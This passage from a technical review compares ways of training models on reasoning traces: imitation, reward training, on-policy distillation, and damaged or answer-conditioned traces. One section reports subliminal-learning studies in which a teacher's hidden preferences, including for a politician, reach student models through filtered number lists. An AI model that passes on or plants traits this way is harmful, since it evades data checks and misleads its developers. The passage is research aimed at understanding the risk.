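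One task showed four playing cards and asked for an arithmetic expression that used them to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10; in the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The starting model solved 11.2% of the changed problems from images. Further imitation reduced this to 5.6%, while reward training raised it to 14.2%. In the other task, the model followed directions through photographs of city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with "left" and "right". Its accuracy fell from 35.7% to 2.5% with further imitation and rose to 45.0% with reward training.

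In another test, the researchers changed only the images. They trained the model on routes in New York and tested it in other cities, where reward training raised its success rate from 16.7% to 77.8% and imitation lowered it to 11.1%. On the card task, reward training also made the model better at recognising the cards, though the reward included a penalty for misreading them.

Imitation can still be necessary before reward training. Chu and colleagues' reward runs all began with imitation, and reward training failed without it because the base model did not follow the required output format. This may be why they seem to favour a two-stage recipe more than Chen and colleagues do. The Qwen models could already follow instructions well, so they benefited less from imitation.

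The imitation data in these tasks also did little to encourage generalisation. Every example used the same instructions and the same rule, so a student could reach a low loss without using the stated rule. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tested this explanation on a text version of the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Students trained with varied instructions could follow rules they had not seen. When the examples also included written reasoning, students could solve harder problems than those they had trained on, and they matched or beat students trained with reinforcement learning.

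This result is good evidence against the claim that imitation can only memorise. It also fits OpenMMReasoner, where models trained on more traces per question tended to score better. But the tasks behind this result had no images, so it doesn't show whether varied traces would have helped with new cities or differently coloured cards. Explaining a rule in writing doesn't supply a visual feature that the student fails to notice.

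### Imitating the student's own traces

*M3OPD-Reasoner* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, November 2026) provides the clearest comparison of the different orders of training. Every run started from Qwen3.5-9B, which already reasons at length before it replies. The training used three kinds of question: science, mathematics and logic with images; image perception, such as charts and counting; and video.

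The first comparison varied which model wrote the traces. One student imitated traces from a larger and newer model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and another imitated traces that Qwen3.5-9B had written itself. Both trace-writing models were given the correct answer.

| Questions | Before imitation | After the stronger teacher's traces | After its own traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and logic | 70.0 | 60.6 | 63.4 |
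| Image perception | 78.9 | 77.2 | 77.7 |
| Video | 53.4 | 59.2 | 59.1 |

Training on the student's own traces harmed its performance on image questions less than training on the stronger teacher's traces, though either set left it worse than before on both kinds of image question. The smaller harm from its own traces supports the idea that it matters how much the traces differ from the student's writing. It would be hard to explain if imitation mainly transferred the teacher's ability.

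The likely reason is that these traces were not much like the student's normal reasoning. The writer already knew the answer, so it explained briefly and seldom checked its work. A student trained on the combined traces for all three kinds of question wrote about 3,500 characters of reasoning on science and mathematics questions, down from 23,400. Some of the lost text was useless, as the share of replies containing loops of repeated lines fell from 38% to 2%, but accuracy also fell.

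Most of that fall comes from We-Math, where the combined student's score dropped from 74.8 to 34.3. Without We-Math, its average loss on science and mathematics is about 1.7 points instead of 6.6. We-Math could also affect the comparison of trace writers, because a 22-point difference there alone would produce the whole gap between 63.4 and 60.6. We-Math is also one of the benchmarks on which Chen and colleagues' students nearly collapsed.

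Reward training then raised the combined student's We-Math score to 79.2. The reward only indicates which of a model's attempts succeeded, so the 45-point gain is unlikely to come from learning new mathematics. More probably, the student could still solve the problems after imitation but had begun to reason or answer in ways that lowered its score. If so, enough reward training can reverse much of the damage from imitation.

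### The order of the stages

Nguyen and colleagues then compared complete training recipes. In some, a single model trained with reinforcement learning on all the questions. In others, three copies of the model each trained on one kind of question, and a student then learned from all three. The overall scores are averages across 21 benchmarks.

| Recipe | Without imitation first | With imitation first |
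|---|---|---|
| One model trained by reward | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Three specialist teachers trained by reward | 75.2 | 74.1 |
| One student of the three teachers | 75.2 | 74.2 |
| The same student after further reward training | 75.9 | 74.8 |

The original model scored 69.4, and imitation alone lowered its score to 67.7. Skipping the imitation stage gave a better result in every row, by 0.9 to 1.1 points. The rows are not independent, since each student learned from the teachers above it, and differences this small could be partly due to chance in training. Still, imitation used 1.35 million extra examples and did not improve the final results.

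The drop is much smaller than the 12.7 points that Chen and colleagues found. Longer reward training may be the main reason, since it had time to undo most of the damage. But Nguyen and colleagues found that models kept the phrasing they had at the start of reward training. Models that had skipped imitation still opened with "The user wants", as the original model did, while those that had imitated traces never did. The science and mathematics specialist wrote about 6,400 characters of reasoning if it had started with imitation and 11,300 if it had not.

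The model that had imitated traces also began reward training with low entropy, meaning that its next-token probabilities were concentrated on fewer options and its attempts varied less. This could hinder GRPO and similar methods, which learn only from differences between attempts. The researchers did not vary entropy on its own, so this mechanism is plausible but unconfirmed here.

The result also depends on the student's earlier training. Lin and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter student gained from imitation, but it started from a version that Alibaba had not yet trained to follow instructions, while Nguyen and colleagues started from the finished model. Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast: imitation lowered the score of their instruction-tuned model by more than twice as many points as that of the version without instruction tuning. Imitation seems to help most when a model has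 not yet learned to reason in writing. Once a developer has trained that skill thoroughly, imitating another model's traces may replace it with a weaker version.

### How on-policy distillation corrects each token

The students in the last two rows of the table learned by on-policy distillation. For each question, the procedure is as follows:

1. The student writes one complete reply.
2. The specialist teacher for that kind of question reads the reply, without writing anything itself. At every position, it gives the probabilities of the 32 tokens it considers most likely to come next.
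3. Training compares these with the probabilities that the student gave to the same tokens, and moves the student's towards the teacher's.

Let p(v) be the student's probability for a token v and q(v) the teacher's. The loss at one position, summed over the teacher's 32 tokens K, is

$$\ell = \sum_{v \in K} \left[\, p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)} - p(v) + q(v) \right]$$

The first term measures how far the student departs from the teacher, with most weight on tokens the student favours. The 32 tokens don't cover the whole vocabulary, so neither model's probabilities over them add up to 1. The other two terms correct for this by making each token's contribution zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise.

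Suppose the student has written "The February bar reaches" and gives "54" a probability of 0.6 and the correct "45" a probability of 0.3. The teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.9. Counting only these two tokens, "54" contributes about 0.94 to the loss and "45" about 0.27, for a total of 1.21. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.2 and 0.7, the total falls to about 0.15.

Unlike ordinary imitation, on-policy distillation addresses exposure bias by training the student on the teacher's predictions for what should follow the student's own mistakes. If the student writes "54", the teacher computes probabilities for the next token given that mistake, and the candidates might include a word that begins a correction.

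It doesn't check whether anything in the reply is true. This stage used no reference answers, so if the teacher also misreads the bar as 54, the student learns to be more confident in the error. Nguyen and colleagues' teachers had one advantage over a much larger model because each started as a copy of the same model as the student, so it was unlikely to see details that the student could not.

The student matched its three teachers almost exactly, with both scoring 75.2 overall, and solved much the same questions. On science and mathematics, the correlation between student and teacher in how often they solved each question was 0.90, though the original model's correlation with the teacher was already 0.84. The gap between the students of the two sets of teachers was about as large as the gap between the teachers. The simplest explanation is that the teachers without an imitation stage were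 better models, and they need not also have been easier to learn from.

Distillation scored 0.8 points higher than training a single model by reward on the same questions, but it used those questions twice, first for the teachers and then for the student. A further round of reward training added 0.7 points. On video questions, this round raised accuracy from 63.2 to 64.1 and halved the length of the reasoning, which suggests that much of the longer text was unnecessary for reaching the answer.

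### Training on traces and then switching reasoning off

None of these comparisons separates the benefit a student gets from writing out its reasoning from the benefit of having trained on reasoning. Xu and colleagues tested this with the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5, which can answer with or without a reasoning phase. They trained it on two versions of a dataset of 7.4 million conversations, some of which included images. Both versions had the same questions, images and visible answers, but one also had a reasoning trace before the answer in about a third of the conversations. They trained the model three times on each version, with different random seeds.

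With the reasoning phase switched off, the model trained on traces scored an average of 2.2 points lower across 14 vision benchmarks than the model trained without them. It did worse on 13 of the 14, and the loss appeared in all three repetitions. With reasoning switched on, it scored 3.8 points higher than the model trained without traces. The average effect on text benchmarks was close to zero in both cases.

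The traces therefore helped the model only when it could write out its reasoning, and didn't make it better at answering directly from images. *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning* reports a different result, in which training on GPT-4o's traces also improved direct answers. The Apertus experiment has a stricter control, because both models trained on the same questions and answers. The small loss in direct answering may have occurred because the model trained on traces had fewer examples of answering without them.

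With reasoning switched on, scores rose by 18.2 points on MMStar and 7.4 on charts, but fell by 2.5 on scanned documents, 4.0 on text in photographs and 4.1 on the competition problems of MathVision. On text-only tasks, mathematics scores rose by 7 to 18 points, but scores on two instruction-following tests fell by 12 to 14, mostly because about a quarter of the reasoning traces became repetitive and never finished.

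To see how imitating reasoning traces affects later reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues compared a model that had imitated traces for text alone with one that had imitated traces for both text and images. They trained each with reinforcement learning for 200 steps on questions without images. The second model started ahead in mathematics and improved more. On other reasoning problems, both improved equally, so the second kept its lead. The two ended up about level at following instructions.

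Xu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of image-based traces can persist through reward training that uses no images. Their result is more favourable to imitation than Nguyen and colleagues', but both models had imitated traces, so the experiment can't show whether skipping imitation would have been better. The second model had also trained on more than twice as many conversations, which could account for some of its lead. The tests after reward training contained no images.

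In part of the text data for the released models, the developers added a trace to a question only if an earlier model, answering without reasoning, failed all eight attempts at it. About 99% of the instruction-following prompts received no trace, compared with 12% to 38% of the questions in four mathematics datasets.

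## Experiments that corrupt, rearrange or replace the traces

Comparisons of whole training recipes change many things at once. A more controlled experiment keeps the questions, the student and the training procedure the same, damages one property of the traces, and measures how much of the benefit disappears. If false steps train a student as well as true ones, the student can't be learning much from the claims in the steps.

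The umbrella trace reads 45 and 25 from the bars and subtracts to get 20. A researcher could replace its digits at random, which leaves the order of the steps intact, or move the subtraction ahead of the readings, which leaves every statement true. A researcher could also substitute a trace about another chart, which is coherent but irrelevant to the question. Nearly all experiments of this kind use text without images.

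### Damaged digits and damaged order

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known tests in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 mathematics traces with correct answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 56.7% to 66.3%. They then trained the same model on damaged versions of the traces.

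Corrupting the content of the steps lowered scores only slightly. A student trained only on traces with wrong final answers scored 63.1%, 3.2 points below the student trained on intact traces. Replacing 70% of the digits with random ones lowered the score by 4.3 points, and removing every phrase such as "wait" lowered it by 3.3.

To disrupt the order of the reasoning, the researchers had a language model split each trace into steps. They then shuffled, deleted or replaced some of the steps, taking the replacements from other problems. They left the written solution that followed the reasoning unchanged.

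| Damage | A third of the steps | Two-thirds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Shuffling, deleting or replacing many of the steps removed the whole benefit of training, and students trained on traces with deleted or replaced steps did worse than the untrained model. Students trained on shuffled steps still wrote long replies and used the usual phrases. Over 92% of their replies opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before they had written any reasoning to reconsider.

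Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. Their results do show a difference, but a smaller one than this suggests. Training on intact traces raised scores by 9.6 points. Traces with wrong answers lost a third of that gain, and traces with random digits lost nearly half. Structural damage to a third of the steps caused losses about as large as those from damaged content, and changing 70% of the digits can't be directly compared with changing 67% of the steps. Differences of three or four points are also close to noise here. Most of the loss from wrong answers comes from three questions on the 30-question AIME, and removing a fifth of the "wait" phrases lowered scores more than removing all of them.

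The digit result has a further twist. When the researchers randomised every digit, accuracy fell to 2.7%. A simple calculation may explain the cliff. If each digit has a 70% chance of replacement by a random digit from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears with probability

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37$$

and each wrong one with probability 0.07. The fine-tuning loss is lowest when the student reproduces these probabilities, and the right digit is then still its most likely choice by a wide margin. With every digit randomised, all ten are equally likely and nothing is left to learn. On this account the student tolerates random errors because it can average them out. It couldn't do that with a teacher that consistently misreads bars as ten units too high, which is closer to the errors that false captions introduce.

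### Traces that end in the wrong answer

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the wrong-answer test on a larger scale. Qwen3-4B made 16 attempts at each of 3,000 mathematics questions, and an automatic checker sorted these into 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones. The researchers trained separate students on each set. These are the students' average scores over five mathematics benchmarks with the standard fine-tuning loss.

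| Student | Before training | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 79% |

Across these students and two versions of the loss, training on incorrect traces kept 94.7% of the gain. Results were similar with a teacher from another family, Gemma, and with much longer traces from Qwen3-4B's thinking mode. When correct traces were scarce, adding incorrect ones helped. A student trained on 512 correct traces averaged 20.4%, while one trained on those plus five times as many incorrect traces averaged 26.4%.

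Training on incorrect traces raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on its training questions from 13.1% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on correct ones, so the students did not simply memorise the wrong answers.

The comparison doesn't fully control for question difficulty, though. Harder questions produce more incorrect attempts, so the incorrect set has a larger share of them. It is also 16% larger. Either difference could hide some harm done by the errors.

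The bigger limitation, which Yu and colleagues point out, is that many of the "incorrect" traces are nearly correct because the teacher was competent. In their printed example, the trace correctly cancels most of the terms in a long product and goes wrong only because the count starts at 2 instead of 1.

A final-answer filter discards traces with wrong answers but keeps those that misread the image and still reach the right answer. The wrong-answer experiments are therefore good evidence that filters throw away useful training data, but they are weak evidence on whether the errors that filters miss are harmless.

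### Traces written for a different problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and paired each problem with a trace from a different problem. Each problem was to find a path through a maze on a 30×30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, and recorded every cell the algorithm considered and closed, so a program could check each step a student model wrote.

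Most of the students were small transformers of about 380 million parameters, trained from scratch so they had no existing abilities to draw on. One group learned only the solutions, another learned correct traces followed by solutions, and a third learned traces from unrelated mazes followed by the correct solutions. The researchers also ran a version with the pretrained model Qwen3-8B. All the students in the table trained on mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, and the other columns show their results on mazes from different algorithms.

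| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch: solutions only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| From scratch: correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| From scratch: swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B: solutions only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B: correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B: swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

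For the students trained from scratch, swapped, irrelevant traces worked about as well as correct ones and far better than none. When the training mazes were open and cave-like, swapped traces worked much better than correct ones, with 89.1% against 56.2% on new mazes of the same kind. A repeat with a different random starting point gave a similar gap. At test time, the students trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search of the given maze. They wrote a search of some other maze and then gave the right path. The path must have come from the maze description, because the trace did not contain it.

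Swapping only some of the traces was worse than swapping all of them. On a smaller training set, accuracy fell to 60.0% with three-quarters of the traces swapped, but with all of them swapped it at least matched the accuracy of the student trained on correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues take this to mean that consistency matters more than correctness. Perhaps a student can learn to ignore traces that are always irrelevant, but can't safely ignore or rely on traces that are only sometimes relevant. That would be a problem for ordinary teacher-generated data, which mix true and false steps.

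The paper also describes the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with the rest, but the table suggests otherwise. The content of the traces clearly mattered for this model. Swapped traces gave the pretrained model no advantage over solutions alone on the first three kinds of maze and lowered its accuracy on the fourth, while correct traces raised accuracy on depth-first mazes from 78.2% to 99.3%.

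In a companion experiment, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, 2025) used rules to write traces for questions about short texts. Each trace gave the type of question and then quoted the relevant fact from the text. In the incorrect version, both the type and the fact were wrong, but the final answer was still right.

| Dataset | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
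|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp (overlapping events) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI (simple stories) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Correct traces beat incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, so the results only weakly support the idea that correctness is irrelevant. More fundamentally, even the correct traces seldom helped. They beat plain answers only on MARCO, and by a useful margin for only one student. Damaging traces that don't help can't show what makes other traces useful. The damage may also have been incomplete, since by the researchers' measure, students trained on incorrect traces still picked the relevant fact in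 57% to 75% of CoTemp questions.

In the study, a right answer was poor evidence of a correct trace. Students trained on correct traces got about 94% of the bAbI answers right, but in one breakdown 72% of all replies paired a right answer with a wrong trace, and only 23% had both right.

### New reasoning for the same answers

A researcher can also replace a trace with a different one that leads to the same answer. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) started with 5,000 examples of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 working on programming tasks. A generator trained on the writing of Alibaba's Qwen models was given each question and Fable's answer, and wrote new reasoning that led to that answer. The student model was Qwen3.5-9B-Base.

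After training on Fable's own reasoning, the student solved 64.6% of the problems on the programming benchmark HumanEval+ and 52.4% on MBPP+, another programming benchmark. After training on the replacement reasoning, it solved 68.3% and 59.5%. The student learned at least as much from the replacements, even though they can't record how Fable reached its answers. Wang suspects that a student learns more easily from text in a familiar style. That would fit Nguyen and colleagues' finding that, on image questions, a model's own traces did less harm than a stronger teacher's.

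The evidence for this explanation is weak. Each result comes from one training run, and the HumanEval+ gain is only six problems out of 164. The student trained with Fable's reasoning fell to 33.5% on that benchmark partway through training before it recovered, so the final gap depends partly on when training stopped. Another student, trained on the reasoning and answers of a large Qwen model, scored only 47.0% and 24.6%, although that text should have been just as familiar.

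A second pair of student models shows more clearly that the text of a trace can matter. Both were trained on the same answers from GPT-6.1-SOL, an OpenAI model, but each got its reasoning traces from a different generator. One student scored 59.2% and 60.1%, and the other scored 3.7% and 6.6%. The weaker student's training traces often restated the answer without deriving it, and its output became full of repetition.

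### Habits, or extra tokens and a format

The results on damaged traces have two main interpretations. The first is that the student learns habits from the traces, such as planning, checking and splitting a problem into parts, and these habits help it use abilities it already has. The second is that a trace gives the student a format to follow and extra tokens in which to compute, and the trace's meaning doesn't matter.

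When Li and colleagues replaced steps in the traces, the traces kept roughly their original length and each step was coherent in itself, but the steps no longer followed from one another. Students trained on these traces wrote long replies full of the right phrases, yet scored below the untrained model. This is evidence against the idea that extra tokens and format fully explain why training on traces helps.

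Other results suggest that the student already had much of the ability. Before training, Yu and colleagues' smallest student answered 6.9% of questions correctly on a typical attempt, but solved 50.5% at least once in 16 attempts. Training on correct traces raised the first figure to 26.5% but the second only to 57.5%. Training on incorrect traces raised them to 25.9% and 56.1%. In both cases, the student mostly became more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. Yu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model only on 444 questions that it already answered correctly at least seven times out of eight. It improved about as much as when trained on 3,000 randomly chosen questions.

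Li and colleagues found a similar limit. Fine-tuning helped their student model about as much as giving it 2 to 16 attempts before fine-tuning and using an answer key to pick the best one. Models that rarely succeeded in eight attempts, such as Llama-3.1-8B on olympiad problems, gained little from training on the traces.

The maze experiments are the best evidence for the other reading, since a student trained from scratch has no existing habits or abilities to draw out, but they don't isolate the effect of extra tokens. A search of the wrong maze is still a correct search of some maze, and it shows thousands of times which cells are adjacent. Training on solutions alone provides far less of this information. Comparing swapped traces with meaningless filler of the same length would separate the effect of this information from that of the extra tokens, but the main results don't include a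 group trained on filler.

The maze and mathematics experiments also differ in whether the altered traces were coherent. Valmeekam and colleagues swapped whole traces, so each one still made sense, while Li and colleagues spliced together steps from different problems, which made the traces incoherent. Training on coherent but irrelevant reasoning might do a student model little harm, even if incoherent reasoning teaches it to reason badly.

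Neither reading covers every result, because the content of the trace did matter when all the digits were randomised, on MARCO, and for Qwen3-8B on depth-first mazes. The maze result may be the most informative. On mazes like those it had trained on, the model could already find the path without a trace, so the trace's content added almost nothing. The content mattered on the depth-first mazes, which were harder and where answering directly often failed.

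### Little direct evidence with images

The obvious next step is to do the same with images. One group of student models would train on accurate captions, another on captions from other images, and a third on captions with consistent misreadings that still lead to the right answer. Such experiments are hard to find, and there may be no published one that changes only whether the visual statements are true. LLaVA-CoT's ablation didn't test this, and neither R1-Onevision nor VLAA-Thinking includes a matched comparison of caption-based traces with traces from a teacher that saw the images.

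The closest evidence concerns how training on ordinary traces affects a model's use of the image. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that standard fine-tuning on reasoning traces often made models rely more on expectations from text and less on the image. They did not falsify the traces, so their results can't show whether false captions would make the problem worse. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports that models trained by reward hardly changed their answers when the visual parts of a trace were corrupted, but did change them when the text was altered. That experiment altered traces only at test time.

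The tolerance for errors in text may not carry over to images. In a mathematics problem, the question states all the numbers, and a pretrained language model is already good at copying them. If the trace contains a false digit, the true one is still there a few lines above. On the umbrella chart, the number 45 appears nowhere in the text. The student has to read it from the height of a bar, and the caption may be its only training in how to do so. If its training captions are wrong in a consistent way, nothing in the text contradicts them. This is only an argument, and a student with good visual perception might tolerate false captions as well as it tolerates false digits.

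### Traits that pass through filtered traces

What a reader can see in a trace isn't necessarily all that the student learns from it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a teacher's traits can reach a student through text that has nothing to do with them, an effect they call subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment as follows:

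1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves, say, owls.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 sequences of random numbers. A filter removes anything that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers, and 10,000 lists go into the training set.
3. A copy of the same model, without the prompt about owls, trains on these lists. A control student trains on lists from a teacher that never had such a prompt.
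4. Both students answer questions such as what their favourite animal is.

The students often picked up the teacher's preference. The largest effects were for politicians, a category the researchers added to the original list of traits. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. The number lists showed almost no sign of the teacher's preference. For a teacher that preferred pandas, a simple classifier trained to tell its lists from the control lists scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5.

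In the original experiments, the effect appeared with code and chain-of-thought traces as well as with number lists. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in all eight further tasks tested, though with large differences between traits. In summarisation, for example, the student almost always picked up a preference for whales but never one for giraffes.

Meaningful text can also pass a teacher's preferences to a student. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers with a favourite animal paraphrased ordinary sentences, and strict checks confirmed that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. The students' preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 percentage points, and by 18.1 points when the sentences expressed the opposite view of dolphins. A filter based on meaning would have passed the first set of paraphrases and might have passed the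 second.

The effect is far from universal. In the replication, Ministral-8B showed almost none of it, and students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. The effect also seems to depend on the student and teacher sharing a base model. Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass traits between different models mostly failed, although *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a later result in which ordinary language carried a trait between architectures.

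Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect also depends on the fine-tuning method and the system prompt. LoRA uses less compute than full fine-tuning because it freezes the model and trains a small add-on to its weights. The add-on's size, called its rank, limits how complex a change it can make. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it did so in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's parameters. It also faded when the system prompt at test time differed from the one used in training. At rank 32, removing the prompt cut the rate from 50.4% to 12.9%.

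Judged by these conditions, LLaVA-CoT is unlikely to be affected, because GPT-4o and Llama come from different developers and Xu and colleagues trained all the student's parameters. The risk is greater for projects that have a model write traces for a copy of itself, as Nguyen and colleagues did, especially if they fine-tune with LoRA. Stricter filtering of the traces wouldn't remove the risk, so a developer would also have to test the model that wrote the traces.

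## Experiments in which the teacher is shown the correct answer

Yu and colleagues' incorrect traces came from a model that attempted each problem without being shown the answer, whereas GPT-4o had the answer in its prompt when it wrote LLaVA-CoT's traces. Text-only experiments from 2026 suggest that a correct trace can be worse for training a student model, sometimes much worse, if the teacher was shown the answer before writing it.

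### Why developers reveal the answer

When a teacher fails every attempt at a question, the final-answer filter removes all of its reasoning for that question, so the training set ends up with a larger share of questions the teacher finds easy. Showing the teacher the correct answer fixes this and takes little compute, because a single attempt then nearly always passes the filter.

The usual reference for this practice is *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), in which a language model trains on its own reasoning. The model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and each round works as follows:

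1. Starting from about ten worked examples, the model writes a rationale and an answer for every question in a dataset.
2. Where its answer is wrong, it tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt.
3. Rationales that end in the correct answer go into the training set, without the mark.
4. The original model trains on this set and then writes the rationales for the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues call the second step rationalization. They added it because problems the model can't solve otherwise contribute nothing to training, so the model never gets better at them and the loop stalls. In their example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct. The model explains that choice, and the training example presents the explanation as if the model had found the answer unaided.

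The method worked well for a weak model. From examples alone, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of sums of up to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without rationales. On a test of common sense, it scored 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

### What the answer changes

In a hypothetical example, a teacher must count the objects in each of 1,000 pictures. It gets 400 right and miscounts the other 600 however often it tries. If it isn't shown the correct answers, about 400 traces pass the filter. Showing it the answers lets nearly all 1,000 pass, but about 60% of those state a count the teacher could not have reached on its own.

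The totals in those 600 traces are correct because they come from the dataset, but the details leading up to them may be false. A teacher that detects five cups but is given seven as the answer has to describe two more, perhaps "one behind the kettle and one partly out of frame". The student then trains on descriptions of cups that may not be in the image.

Let r be a trace, q the question (with its image, if there is one) and a the correct answer. An answer-blind teacher samples from P(r | q), and the filter keeps the samples that end in a. A teacher with the answer in its prompt samples from P(r | q, a). On paper these could be the same thing, since conditioning on the answer ought to mean selecting the traces that reach it:

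$$P(r \mid q, a) = \frac{P(r \mid q)}{P(a \mid q)} \quad \text{if } r \text{ ends in } a, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

A prompted language model instead treats the answer as more text in the prompt and writes what usually follows such a prompt. Showing the teacher the answer therefore changes the data in two ways. The teacher now produces traces for questions it can't solve on its own, as in the counting example, and its traces for questions it can solve differ from the ones it would have written unaided. The second effect is easier to isolate, and it is large.

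### The same problems with and without the answer

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write reasoning traces for mathematics problems under two prompts. One gave only the problem, and the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept only traces with correct final answers for the 935 problems that the model had solved under both prompts. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the traces from each prompt. All figures are averages over three training runs.

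| Test | Trained on answer-blind traces | Trained on answer-conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva (university science) | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (harder competitions) | 71.7 | 44.4 |

The original model scored 95.2 on MATH-500, so training on its own answer-blind traces did not lower its score, while training on the answer-conditioned traces lowered it by about 16 points. There was no gap on the easiest of the five difficulty levels, but it was about 20 points on the two hardest.

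The teacher could solve all 935 problems unaided, so these losses come from how it wrote when it had the answer, not from problems it couldn't solve.

The answer-conditioned traces were also shorter, by about 5,800 characters on average. To test whether the shorter length caused the loss, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its counterpart and trained another student on the cut traces. That student scored 95.0, so length explains almost none of the loss.

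The traces did differ in where the correct answer first appeared. It was in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of the answer-conditioned traces, compared with 26.6% of the answer-blind ones, where it presumably often appeared by chance because many answers are small numbers. The student trained on answer-conditioned traces learned the same pattern. On test problems, where it was not shown the answer, it stated its eventual answer early 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the student trained on answer-blind traces. Part of this gap reflects longer replies, and it shrinks to between 2 and 4 points when "early" means within a fixed number of characters instead of the first fifth of the text.

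The answer-conditioned student was trained on shorter traces but wrote replies about 29% longer than the answer-blind student's. It never reached an answer in 7.4% of its replies, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. Unfinished replies can explain at most 7 points of the 16-point gap between them. On problems that both students finished, the answer-conditioned student was still 9.5 points worse.

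### Seeing the answer, or having to reach it

The harmful prompt included both the correct answer and an instruction to write reasoning that arrives at it. Lee and colleagues separated the two by keeping the answer in the prompt and changing only the instruction.

| What the teacher received | Student's score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 95.1 |
| The answer, and a request for reasoning that arrives at it | 78.9 |
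| The answer, and an instruction to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end | 90.7 |
| The answer, with a neutral instruction ("final-check") | 93.7 |
| The answer, with another neutral instruction ("out-of-band") | 94.3 |

The instruction caused most of the damage. Merely showing the teacher the answer lowered the student's score by about one point, or perhaps two, since an answer-blind student trained with the same memory-saving settings as the two neutral ones scored 96.2 in its single run. Asking the teacher for a derivation first recovered about 12 of the 16 points lost, so it is a useful but incomplete fix for a developer who has to reveal the answer.

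To narrow down the cause further, the researchers divided the 935 answer-conditioned traces into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that did not, and trained a student on each group. In the first run, the student trained on the early group scored 64.2 and the other scored 86.2. Students trained on answer-blind traces for the same two sets of problems scored 94.0 and 94.8, so the choice of problems doesn't explain the gap. The researchers then deleted only the line that first gave the answer from each early trace, typically about 1.4% of the text, and the score rose from 64.2 to 88.8.

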